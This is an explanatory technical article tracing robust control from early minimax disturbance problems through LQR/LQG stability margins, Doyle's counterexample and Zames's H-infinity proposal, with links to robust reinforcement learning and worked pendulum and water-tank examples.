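# From H-infinity Robust Control to Robust Reinforcement Learning

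## Feedback control, learned policies and the vocabulary they share

A feedback controller is a device or program that steers a machine by measuring its behaviour and correcting it. A controller that works on a mathematical model of the machine may fail on the machine itself, and both H-infinity control and robust reinforcement learning were developed to address this problem. In H-infinity control, the engineer designs the controller for the worst disturbance of bounded energy and treats errors in the model as another such disturbance. Robust reinforcement learning has the same aim for controllers that a computer learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

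A controller that keeps a pendulum upright can fail if the pendulum becomes heavier. Suppose a motorised pivot balances an almost weightless one-metre rod with a 1 kg weight at the top. When the rod leans by a small angle θ, in radians, gravity pulls it over with a torque of about 9.8θ newton-metres. A controller that pushes back with 20θ, plus some damping, keeps the pendulum up. With a 3 kg weight, gravity's torque rises to about 29.4θ but the controller still pushes back with 20θ, so the pendulum falls. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya tested a learned controller by making this change of weight and also changing the friction.

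Pushing back harder would have saved this pendulum, but it uses more energy, amplifies sensor noise, and can itself cause a fall if the motor responds late. Control engineers therefore have to decide how to describe disturbances, how much performance to give up for protection against them, and how to verify the margin that remains. The question here is which of their lessons carried over to robust reinforcement learning.

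### Plant, controller and disturbance

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state x is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the plant does next; for the pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. Much of the theory starts from a linear plant that moves in discrete time steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + C w(t)

The matrices A, B and C are fixed. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns measurements into the control input u. The disturbance w is any input that the controller does not set.

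If the controller measures the whole state and applies u = −Kx, the plant without disturbance follows x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t). This closed loop is stable if the state decays to zero from every starting point, which happens exactly when all eigenvalues of A − BK have magnitude below one. Feedback can stabilize a plant that is unstable by itself, like the upright pendulum.

The performance output z collects the signals the designer wants to keep small. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (Zheng, Pai and Tang, 2023) makes the usual choice, stacking the weighted state on the weighted control input so that |z|² = xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Increasing Q penalizes state deviations more heavily, and increasing R does the same for control effort.

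The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises the sum of |z|² over time when it can measure the full state. It is a constant gain:

u = −Kx, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

Here P is the solution of a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, which standard software solves from A, B, Q and R.

Often the sensors deliver only part of the state, and with noise: y = Mx + v. (Many textbooks write C for the matrix M.) Differentiating a measured position to obtain a velocity amplifies the noise, as MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) points out, so engineers use an estimator instead. The Kalman filter runs a copy of the model and corrects it at each step by the gap between the actual and the predicted measurement:

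x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L (y(t) − M x̂(t))

The gain L follows from a second Riccati equation, into which the noise variances enter. Linear quadratic Gaussian control (LQG) joins the two parts. It applies the LQR gain to the estimate, u = −K x̂, and this minimises the long-run average cost under Gaussian noise:

J = lim (1/N) E[ Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) ] as N grows

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) gives these formulas in full. Both gains depend on the model, so LQG is optimal for the plant as the designer modeled it.

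### Average case and worst case

LQG rests on an average-case criterion. It takes the disturbance to be white noise, random and uncorrelated from one step to the next, and minimises the expected cost. A worst-case criterion assigns no probabilities. It needs a measure of size, and the usual one is energy, the sum of squares over time:

‖w‖² = Σ |w(t)|²

Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, explain the name with a current through a one-ohm resistor, where the integral of the squared current is the energy in the physical sense. The worst-case gain of a stable closed loop that starts at rest, also called its H-infinity norm, is then

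largest ‖z‖ / ‖w‖ over all nonzero disturbances of finite energy

The attenuation level γ is an upper bound that a design places on the worst-case gain. *Uncertainty (in) modelling* explains that, for a linear system, this gain equals the peak of the frequency response, so the worst disturbance concentrates its energy near the frequency that the loop amplifies most.

The two criteria can favour different controllers even on the smallest plant. Let x be the water level in a tank, measured from its target, with a pump u and an unpredictable inflow w:

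x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |z|² = x² + u²

LQR gives u = −0.62x. Under white noise of unit variance, its average cost is 1.62, the lowest possible, and its worst-case gain is 1.90. The controller u = −x, which cancels the whole deviation in one step, has an average cost of 2.00 and a worst-case gain of 1.41, the lowest possible for any controller that measures x. LQR does worst under a long, steady inflow. If one unit flows in at every step, the level settles 1.62 units above target under LQR and 1 unit above target under u = −x.

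So the second controller's average cost is 24 per cent higher and its worst-case gain is 26 per cent lower. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether steady inflows occur. If they rarely do, the extra cost is conservatism, meaning performance given up to guard against cases that cannot occur or rarely do.

One reason to accept the worst-case view is that model error seldom looks like noise. In the pendulum with the 3 kg weight, each newton-metre from the motor produces a third of the acceleration that the model predicts, as if a disturbance cancelled two-thirds of every correction. More generally, Morimoto and Doya note that disturbances from model error can be strongly correlated, so the Gaussian assumption may not hold. A bound on the worst-case gain also covers correlated signals, and the small-gain theorem uses such a bound to guarantee stability.

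### Gain margin and phase margin

Stability margins measure how wrong the model can be before the closed loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response can differ from the model while the loop stays stable. The first pendulum controller pushes back with 20θ and needs at least 9.8θ, so its lower gain margin is 9.8/20 = 0.49. Tripling the weight multiplies the response to the motor by 0.33, which is below this limit, so the loop becomes unstable.

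The phase margin is the largest phase shift, in degrees, under which the loop stays stable. Phase describes timing, so a delay shifts every sinusoidal signal by an angle that grows with its frequency. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) analyzes a third-order plant under a constant gain of 25. The loop has an upper gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1 degrees, the latter at a frequency of 1.78 radians per second. An extra delay of about 0.29 seconds would use up that phase margin.

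Each of these two numbers measures tolerance to one error alone. Seiler and colleagues also construct a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and gain margins of 0.2 and 2.1, yet a small simultaneous change in gain and phase can destabilise it.

A low worst-case gain also does not guarantee wide margins against every kind of model error. In the tank, u = −x stays stable until the pump is twice as strong as the model predicts, whereas LQR tolerates a factor of 3.2. If the error is instead in the coefficient of x, which the model puts at 1, u = −x tolerates the larger error, remaining stable up to a true value of 2, compared with 1.62 for LQR. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify the kind of error.

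### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually describes the plant as a Markov decision process. In state s the policy picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the learner receives a reward r. When the policy receives only noisy or partial observations of the state, the process is called partially observable. The goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor β between 0 and 1.

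The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under a given policy. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + β V(s′) ]

Actor-critic methods learn from this recursion without requiring the transition probabilities. The critic is a learned estimate of value, which the algorithm moves towards r + βV(s′) after each step. The actor is the policy, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters to favour actions to which the critic assigns a high value.

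Venkataraman and Seiler obtain LQG as a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations by setting the reward to −(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) and averaging it over time instead of discounting it. With discounting, a policy can have a finite value even though the closed loop is unstable. For example, if the state grows by 2 per cent per step, the quadratic cost grows by about 4 per cent, and with a discount factor of β = 0.95 the discounted sum is still finite.

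The expectation in these definitions makes ordinary reinforcement learning an average-case method. The worst-case counterpart is the robust Markov decision process, which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, state as

maximise over policies π the lowest value of J(π, P) over all P in a set 𝒫

where J is the expected total reward and each P is one possible law of transition. The designer has to choose the set 𝒫, much as the H-infinity designer has to choose where w enters and how to weight it.

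The correspondence between the two vocabularies largely follows the notation appendix of Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*.

| Control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| plant | environment |
| controller | policy; the agent that carries it out |
| state x | state s |
| control input u | action a |
| measurement y | observation o |
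| cost per step | reward r, with the sign reversed |
| cost-to-go | value function V, with the sign reversed |
| disturbance w | often implicit in the transition probabilities |
| attenuation level γ | no standard counterpart |
| usually no discounting | discount factor, written β here and γ in many papers |

The last two rows often cause confusion. Vernade and colleagues write γ for the discount factor, as is usual in reinforcement learning, while Morimoto and Doya write γ for the attenuation level. Here γ always means the attenuation level.

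Even between control papers, the number may need converting before it can be compared. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) bounds the ratio ‖z‖/‖w‖ by γ, as above. *Beyond Quadratic Costs* (2025) uses γ to bound the ratio of the energies, which is the square of that ratio, so a value of 4 corresponds to an attenuation level of 2. The worst-case cost that Zheng and colleagues minimise is also the square of the worst-case gain.

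### Four kinds of uncertainty

Both literatures use the word uncertainty for several different things. One is an outside disturbance, a force or input that arises independently of the controller. Doyle and colleagues give the example of the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose mirror has 36 segments that a control system must keep aligned while wind gusts and temperature changes push them out of place.

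A model has wrong parameters when its equations have the right form but contain a wrong number, such as the pendulum's weight. The designer can describe this error with an interval for each uncertain number.

Missing dynamics are behaviour that no choice of parameters in the model can reproduce, such as an omitted delay or vibration. Doyle and colleagues consider a motor whose model omits a delay of up to 0.1 seconds. The model is nearly right at low frequencies, but its relative error reaches 200 per cent at high frequencies, so their bound on the error grows with frequency.

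Measurement error affects the signal the controller receives. It reaches the plant only through the controller's response, so a high-gain controller passes on more of it.

Robust reinforcement learning groups uncertainties differently. Chen and colleagues sort methods by the part of the interaction that changes between training and use. Their observation shift corresponds to measurement error, and their latency shift is one form of missing dynamics. Their dynamics shift, however, includes both changed physical parameters and external forces, which a control engineer would treat separately. An external force of limited size can push the state of a stable linear loop away from its target but cannot make the loop unstable, whereas a changed parameter can.

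## Worst-case disturbance problems before H-infinity, 1940s to 1970s

The oldest problem in the worst-case literature involves an external disturbance but no choice of controller. In the 1940s B. V. Bulgakov, a Soviet specialist in mechanics, asked how far a disturbance of limited size can push a linear system from its target. Bugrov (2011), in *Bulgakov problem of the accumulation of perturbations*, looks for the bounded input that makes the state as large as possible at a fixed time.

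For a single state variable the answer takes a few lines. Let h(k) be the effect of a unit push k steps later. A system that starts at rest then ends at

x(T) = h(1) w(T−1) + h(2) w(T−2) + … + h(T) w(0)

If each push is limited to size 1, the worst disturbance has size 1 at every step, and its direction follows the sign of h(k). The largest deviation is the sum of all |h(k)|. *On maximal deviation of linear system* (Zhermolenko, 2012) solves the problem analytically for linear systems with several state variables and one disturbance. The worst case there is also a relay signal, which jumps between its two limits. In an oscillating system, it switches in time with the oscillation. In the water tank under LQR, h(k) never changes sign, so the worst disturbance is the steady inflow that leaves the level 1.62 units above target.

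### Energy bounds and per-step bounds

Bulgakov's limit applies to each moment separately. The other common limit, on which H-infinity control rests, is a budget α for the energy of the whole run:

per-step bound: |w(t)| ≤ 1 at every step

energy bound: Σ |w(t)|² ≤ α

The two admit very different signals, as a run of 40 steps shows.

| Disturbance over 40 steps | Energy | Size at most 1 per step | Energy at most 1 | Energy at most 40 |
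|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at a single step | 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 0.158 at every step | 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 1 at every step | 40 | allowed | excluded | allowed |
| 6.32 at a single step | 40 | excluded | excluded | allowed |

No single budget reproduces the per-step bound. A budget of 1 rules out the steady inflow, and a budget of 40 allows a single-step disturbance six times as large as the per-step bound permits. In the tank under LQR, the worst final deviation is 1.62 units with the per-step bound, 1.08 with a budget of 1 and 6.84 with a budget of 40. The disturbance that causes the 6.84-unit deviation has 85 per cent of its energy in the final step.

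Such hoarding is the main objection to energy budgets. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, point out that wind, sensor noise and model error do not keep track of the past or coordinate to use up a budget. They consider the per-step bound more suitable for practical control, especially where a disturbance persists. But this bound is still partly artificial, because in their formulation the worst disturbance at each step depends on the current state and control input. Model error fits neither bound well, since the disturbance it causes grows with the state and the control input. A bound on the worst-case gain, which is a ratio, handles that better. The force-limited adversaries used in deep reinforcement learning since 2017 are closer to Bulgakov's per-step limit.

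### The first games against nature

In the early 1960s researchers added a controller to Bulgakov's problem. In this version, a designer picks the control input to keep a cost low, while an imagined opponent picks the disturbance to raise it. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) credits the first versions to two Soviet researchers, Gadzhiev (1962) for the energy bound and Stikhin (1963) for the per-step bound. Gadzhiev found that the best controller for a linear plant can be nonlinear. In 1964 Peter Dorato and Rudolf Drenick brought the idea to Western engineers by proposing to treat the control of an uncertain system as a game between the controller and nature.

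David Salmon, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, applied the worst-case criterion to unknown constants in *Minimax Controller Design* (1967). These constants are parameters and starting values that lie in a known range and stay fixed during the run. One example is an object with an unknown friction coefficient between 0 and 2. It starts at rest one unit from its target, and the controller pushes it back in proportion to its position and velocity. The cost function is the integral of squared position, squared velocity and squared control input.

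Salmon compared two worst-case criteria. The first minimises the largest cost over all values of v. The second minimises the largest percentage by which the cost exceeds the best achievable for the same v. Salmon's formulas and gains give these costs at the two ends of the range:

| Controller | Cost at v = 0 | Cost at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| best possible if v is known | 1.73 | 2.65 |
| smallest worst-case cost | 2.65 | 2.65 |
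| smallest worst-case percentage loss | 1.76 | 2.69 |

The first criterion lowers the cost by less than 2 per cent at v = 2, but its cost at v = 0 is 53 per cent above the optimum. The second keeps the cost within 1.9 per cent of the optimum for every v. Critics already called worst-case design too pessimistic, and Salmon's example suggests that the pessimism can come from the choice of cost as much as from the worst-case principle. Salmon did not reject the first criterion, which suits problems where the worst performance itself matters most.

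### Why the order of moves matters

The designer must choose a controller u without knowing the disturbance w. A worst-case problem therefore has the min-max form, which finds the most harmful w for each u and then picks the u for which that harm is smallest. In the reverse problem, max-min, the opponent chooses w first and the designer responds knowing w. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, because extra information cannot hurt the designer.

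A single step of the water tank shows the difference. The level starts at x, the inflow w has size at most 1, and the cost is

x² + u² + 2(x + u + w)²

where the weight of 2 on the final level stands in for the costs of later steps. Suppose the level starts on target, at x = 0. If the designer moves first, any pumping gives the opponent a direction in which to push, so the best choice is u = 0 and the cost is 2. If the opponent moves first with w = 1, the designer answers with u = −2/3 and the cost is only 2/3.

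The gap between the two values is (2 − |x|)²/3 for starting levels up to 2 units from target, and zero for levels further away. At x = 4, the designer's best choice is u = −3.33, which leaves the level above target, so the opponent does best to push it further up. The designer can predict this and so gains nothing from knowing w in advance. The pair u = −3.33, w = 1 is a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone, and the order of moves no longer matters.

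Saddle points are convenient because the designer can find them by setting derivatives to zero. However, Salmon reported that they occur "rarely indeed" in the worst-case design of controllers for uncertain systems.

### Witsenhausen's warning

In *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* (1968), Hans Witsenhausen of Bell Laboratories studied a continuous-time linear system with bounded control and bounded disturbance. The controller receives the state only at fixed sampling times, and the cost is a convex or concave function of the final state. Witsenhausen gave an algorithm that finds the controller with the best guaranteed performance, using simple descriptions of the sets of states the system can reach. He also cautioned that a discrete minimax principle, the natural counterpart of the optimality conditions in ordinary optimal control, is generally incorrect for such problems.

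The reason is that "a global minimax need not be a local minimax," as Witsenhausen put it (quoted in Rawlings and Mannini, 2025, *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*). In optimisation without an opponent, by contrast, a global minimum is always a local minimum, and a global saddle point is likewise a local saddle point.

For example, for the tank at x = 0, the correct control input is u = 0, and the two worst disturbances are w = 1 and w = −1. A local search that considers only disturbances close to w = 1 moves away from u = 0, because changing the input to u = −0.1 seems to lower the cost from 2 to 1.63. But with that input, w = −1 raises the cost to 2.43.

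Letting the players take turns does not help. The best reply to w = 1 is u = −2/3, the worst disturbance for that u is w = −1, the best reply to that is u = 2/3, and the worst disturbance is then w = 1 again. Both control inputs have a worst-case cost of 6, three times the optimum. Any method that trains a controller and its opponent in turn can fall into this kind of cycle.

Salmon's thesis contains a remedy, an algorithm for problems with constant unknowns. The algorithm keeps a list of the worst cases found so far and designs the controller against the whole list. It then searches for a new worst case, adds it and repeats, until the new case is no worse than those already listed. Salmon proved that the algorithm converges whether or not a saddle point exists. In the tank example, it needs two rounds. Once the list holds both w = 1 and w = −1, the design step returns u = 0.

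Rawlings and Mannini call Witsenhausen's warning "underemphasized for decades" and credit Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan with its modern rediscovery. In a 2020 paper, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan examined what local optimality should mean in min-max problems where the cost is neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising one. Most min-max problems in machine learning are of this kind. Earlier work had often used a local version of the saddle point, which ignores the order in which the players move. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the right definition as still under debate.

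### Partial measurements and exponential costs

In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973) extended the worst-case approach to controllers that lack full measurements. They assumed no probabilities, only that each uncertain quantity lies in a given set, and proposed dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. The controller then needs a summary of everything it has measured, comparable to the Kalman filter's estimate in LQG.

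If only the final state matters, the set of states that the measurements have not ruled out can serve as the summary. Suppose the tank's level is between 2 and 3, the pump removes 2 units, and the inflow is between −1 and 1. The next level is then between −1 and 2. A reading of 1.2 from a sensor accurate to within 0.5 narrows this range to between 0.7 and 1.7. With many state variables, such sets become hard to store and compute, and Bertsekas and Rhodes found only a limited class of problems in which splitting the controller into an estimator and an actuator simplifies the work.

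David Jacobson, at the University of the Witwatersrand, started from random noise and arrived at a game. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, replaced the expected cost by the expected exponential of the cost, which gives rare, very costly outcomes much more weight. The criterion is known as risk-sensitive. In the one-step tank, let w be Gaussian with variance σ² and let the designer minimise E[exp(½ρ · cost)] with ρ > 0. For a quadratic cost, a standard Gaussian integral gives

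E[exp(½ρ · cost)] = constant × exp(½ρ · max over w of [cost − λw²]), with λ = 1/(ρσ²)

The constant does not depend on u. Minimising the left side is therefore the same as playing against an opponent who chooses w and pays a price of λ per unit of energy. The solution is

u = −2λx / (3λ − 2)

When the designer is nearly indifferent to risk, ρ is small, λ is large and the controller gain approaches 2/3, the LQR gain for this one-step problem. As λ falls towards 2, the controller gain rises towards 1, the value that gives the tank its lowest possible worst-case gain. At λ = 2 and below, the expected exponential cost is infinite whatever the designer does.

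Jacobson proved the equivalence for linear systems in general. The optimal controller is linear, but its feedback gain depends on the noise covariance, unlike the LQG gain. When ρ is negative, the designer seeks risk and the second player cooperates. The equivalence means that a worst-case controller can also be the best controller for a purely random disturbance, if the designer is risk-averse enough.

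### Why the programme stalled

LQG and the analysis of small parameter changes dominated control research in the 1960s and early 1970s. By the late 1970s, early attempts at worst-case design had still not produced sufficiently general methods for constructing robust controllers. *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) attributes this to the fact that controllers that react over time require dynamic games, whose theory was then in its infancy. The theory was weakest on information structures, the rules for what each player knows at each move.

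Mannini and Rawlings blame the gap between min-max and max-min, and the failure of local search that Witsenhausen had described. The two explanations overlap. In the tank at x = 0, the cost changes by a factor of three depending on whether the designer knows the disturbance before acting, and in a run of many steps the same question arises at each step. Work resumed in the West after 1981, when George Zames posed the energy-bounded problem in terms of frequency response. The theory that followed mostly assumed a system that starts at rest, and it had little connection to the earlier work on games.

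### A solution for every starting state

*Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) solved the energy-bounded game for linear plants with any starting state. The method replaces the limit on the disturbance's energy with a penalty on that energy, as in Jacobson's game. The designer solves the game for a fixed penalty weight λ, then adjusts λ until the opponent's best disturbance meets the limit. Finding λ is a convex search over one variable, however many steps the run has.

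For one step of the tank with a budget of 1, the result is

u = −x if |x| ≤ 2, and otherwise u = −(2/3)(x + 1) for positive x and u = −(2/3)(x − 1) for negative x

| Starting level x | Price λ | Control input u | Gain −u/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.33 | −3.33 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 7.33 | −7.33 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 14.00 | −14.00 | 0.70 |

Near the target, the penalty λ on each unit of the opponent's energy is at its lower limit of 2. If λ were below 2, each unit of energy would add more to the opponent's payoff than the penalty subtracts, and the game would have no finite solution. With λ fixed at 2, the controller's gain is constant, and the controller is the linear H-infinity one. The tank's lowest possible worst-case gain is the square root of 2, or 1.41.

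Far from the target the same inflow does more damage, because the cost grows with the square of the level. The price has to rise to keep the opponent within the budget. In the general solution the disturbance enters the Riccati equation with a factor of 1/λ, so its influence fades as λ grows and the LQR equation remains. Put simply, a disturbance of size 1 hardly matters to a controller that has to remove a deviation of 20. (The published proof has λ falling to its lower limit for large starting states. The table shows the opposite, as does the optimality condition that Mannini and Rawlings derived later, but the LQR limit itself holds.)

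The boundary between the two regimes depends on the plant and the length of the run. For the tank over a longer run, Mannini and colleagues put it at 1.73 units. In another of their examples, a plant that is stable without control, the H-infinity gain is 0.4 and the LQR gain is 0.1, and the H-infinity gain is optimal only exactly at the target. In both examples, the min-max problem has a saddle point only outside the H-infinity region.

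When the disturbance is bounded at each step, Mannini and Rawlings need a separate multiplier for each step. In their simulations with this bound, a controller that starts far from the target soon settles near the H-infinity solution and stays there for most of the run. When the bound is on the disturbance's total energy, the controller stays between H-infinity and LQR. The difference probably arises because, under a per-step bound, the state shrinks under control while the permitted disturbance does not. The ordinary linear H-infinity controller may therefore perform almost as well as the optimal one against persistent disturbances.

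The nonlinear controller's measured benefits are modest. Mannini and colleagues simulated two plants for 12,000 steps against computed worst-case disturbances, using random ones wherever the worst case was not unique. The value of the cost function was about 8 per cent lower than under standard H-infinity control. In one plant the reduction disappeared once the state entered the H-infinity region, but it lasted in the other. The results assume a linear, exactly known plant and a fully measured state.

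The min-max controller often performs worse than LQR against ordinary disturbances. Rawlings and Mannini ran large sets of simulations on a car suspension, with bumps, ramps and vibrations in the road, and on a chemical reactor with changes in its feed. LQR did better in 70.1 per cent of the suspension cases and 69.9 per cent of the reactor cases.

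## Optimal controllers without margins and the origin of H-infinity control, 1977 to 1982

LQR has wide stability margins, even though its formulas make no allowance for model error. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, showed that a continuous-time LQR loop stays stable however much more strongly the plant responds to the control input than the model predicts. It also tolerates a response just over half as strong as predicted, or a phase error of up to 60 degrees. With several control inputs, these limits hold even when the model is wrong about all of them at once.

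This research began with failures of LQG control. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall that in the mid-1970s an LQG controller for the Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. An LQG study for the F-8C Crusader, a fighter aircraft, also gave disappointing results. Michael Athans of MIT, who had been a leading proponent of LQG, wanted to find out what was wrong with it. His student P. K. Wong proved the gain limits for LQR in 1975, and Safonov and Athans then added the phase limit, but neither result covered LQG.

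### Why LQR has margins

Take a continuous-time plant with one control input, ẋ = Ax + Bu, and let r be the weight on u². LQR applies u = −Kx with K = BᵀP/r, where P solves the Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA + Q − PBBᵀP/r = 0

Now cut the loop at the plant input and feed in a sine wave of frequency ω. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and comes back multiplied by −L(jω), where

L(s) = K(sI − A)⁻¹B

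L(jω) is a complex number whose size is the amplification around the loop and whose angle is the phase shift. If L = −1 at some frequency, the wave comes back unchanged and sustains itself, so the loop is on the edge of instability. The distance from L to −1, |1 + L|, measures how close the loop is to instability.

The Riccati equation fixes a minimum for this distance. Adding and subtracting sP, then multiplying by Bᵀ(−sI − Aᵀ)⁻¹ on the left and by (sI − A)⁻¹B on the right, turns it into a statement about L. In the case where the cost penalises a single output of the plant with response G(s), *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) gives it as

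|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + |G(jω)|²/r

The last term is never negative, so |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency. In the complex plane, L stays outside a circle of radius 1 around the point −1.

Both margins follow from this circle. If the plant responds k times as strongly as the model predicts, the loop reaches the edge of instability when kL = −1, or L = −1/k. For every k above 1/2, this point lies inside the circle, which L never enters. A phase error rotates L without changing its size, so it can bring L to −1 only from a point where |L| = 1. Every such point outside the circle is at least 60 degrees away from −1.

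The guarantee does not fully carry over to discrete time, where LQR in the water tank tolerates a pump up to 3.2 times as strong as modeled. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) constructs a discrete-time LQR problem whose upper gain margin approaches zero as one parameter does. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, show that with several inputs the margins can also vanish if the weight matrix R is not diagonal. They add that the response of any physical loop falls off so fast at high frequencies that |1 + L| must drop below 1 somewhere. The inequality therefore holds exactly only for the model.

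Engineers disagree about how useful the guarantee is. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, says it has no practical value. But *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) counts it as an advantage of LQR over backstepping, a nonlinear design method. Both methods have equally large margins at the flight condition it studies, but only LQR guarantees margins at every condition that a production design must cover.

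### Doyle's counterexample

LQR needs measurements of the whole state. John Doyle, working for Honeywell, asked whether any margins remain when a Kalman filter has to estimate it. The complete abstract of Doyle (1978), *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." The proof is an example with two states:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is white noise of intensity σ and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The model assumes m = 1, while the true value may differ. The cost to minimise is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller and filter have simple gains:

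u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

filter correction d(y − x̂₁) for both estimates, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The plant and the filter together have four states, so the stability of the loop depends on a polynomial of degree four. All its coefficients must be positive, and m appears in two of them:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

For q = σ = 1000, both f and d are about 33.7 and their product is about 1,135. The loop can then be stable only if m lies between about 0.972 and 1.0009. An actuator 0.1 per cent stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable.

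These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The full stability test for the polynomial raises the lower limit slightly. The table gives the exact ranges and those for LQR on the same plant with both states measured.

| q and σ | Stable values of m under LQR | Stable values of m under LQG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 100 | above 0.16 | 0.938 to 1.007 |
| 1000 | above 0.06 | 0.973 to 1.0009 |

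Raising q is equivalent to reducing the penalty on control effort, and raising σ makes the filter give its measurements more weight. Engineers commonly used both adjustments to make a loop less sensitive to errors. Under LQR, a higher q widens the stable range of m, but Doyle pointed out that under LQG the two adjustments together narrow it. However small q and σ are, df is at least 16, so the loop is always unstable for m above 1.0625.

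The failure occurs because the LQG loop response at zero frequency is almost exactly at the critical point, −1. When m = 1, this response is L = −df/(1 + df), which is −0.9991 for q = σ = 1000, so a tiny increase in m moves it past −1. With both states measured, L is zero at that frequency.

Doyle's example plant is unstable without control, but he noted that margins can become arbitrarily small for stable plants too, including ones without the properties that usually make a plant hard to control. He concluded that LQG designers, like their predecessors, have to test the margins of each design. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) shows that this warning still applies. It compares LQG controllers with a hand-tuned one for the alignment system of a LIGO detector. Every LQG controller that outperforms the hand-tuned one on both performance measures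 has a poor phase margin, and the paper's remedy is to add an H-infinity bound to the LQG problem. Venkataraman and Seiler found, on an LQG example, that reinforcement learning can produce equally fragile policies.

Doyle also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise as a repair. The fictitious noise in effect stands in for an error in the model. Suppose the filter design for this plant assumes that w enters only the second equation, where the control input acts, and has an intensity of one million. With q = 1, the loop then tolerates values of m from 0.52 to 6.05, but the filter is no longer the best estimator for the real noise. This technique became known as loop transfer recovery, and *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) traces a large body of research in the 1980s back to the counterexample.

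### Errors in several loops at once

Gain and phase margins have a further weakness in plants with several inputs. Engineers usually measured them in one loop at a time, with every other loop assumed to be exactly as modeled. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with two states and two inputs:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u₂

The controller is u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. Each loop by itself tolerates any increase in gain, or a complete loss of it. Suppose the first input also acts weakly on the second state, adding a term εu₁ to the second equation. The system then becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.08. Tests of the separate loops cannot reveal this instability, which arises because the factor of 50 in the first equation amplifies the small effect and feeds it back.

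Such an example requires a measure that covers all inputs and outputs together. One such measure is the worst-case gain, the largest amplification over every combination of input signals. In the late 1970s, control engineers began to compute it at each frequency as the largest singular value of the response matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

### Zames's proposal

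Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, replaced LQG's exact plant model with a set of possible plants, and its known noise statistics with a set of possible disturbances. The set of plants contains every plant whose difference from the model has a gain within a given bound. The designer then looks for the controller that minimizes the worst-case gain from disturbance to output. H-infinity control is named after H∞, the space of stable frequency responses with a finite peak.

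Zames chose the worst case because it lets gains be bounded through a chain of systems. A system's gain is the most it can amplify energy, and the gain of two systems in series is at most the product of their gains. Model errors travel around a feedback loop through such chains. He did not choose the worst case for its realism, and his paper states that minimax methods do not necessarily describe uncertainty more faithfully than LQG.

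The average-case measure lacks this property. For example, a filter might amplify signals tenfold in 1 per cent of the frequency range and block everything else. If the input is white noise of variance 1, the output has variance 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the filter's average-case size is 1. Two such filters in series amplify signals a hundredfold in the same band, and the output variance is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The pair therefore has size √100 = 10, although each filter alone has size 1. The worst-case gain is 10 for each filter and 100 for the pair, which is the product of the two gains.

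Zames studied the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L), the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance on the output. The peak of S cannot be below 1, because the loop gain L of any physical system falls toward zero at very high frequencies, where feedback leaves disturbances unchanged. Minimizing the peak is therefore meaningful only if S is multiplied by a weight W that is large at the frequencies that matter.

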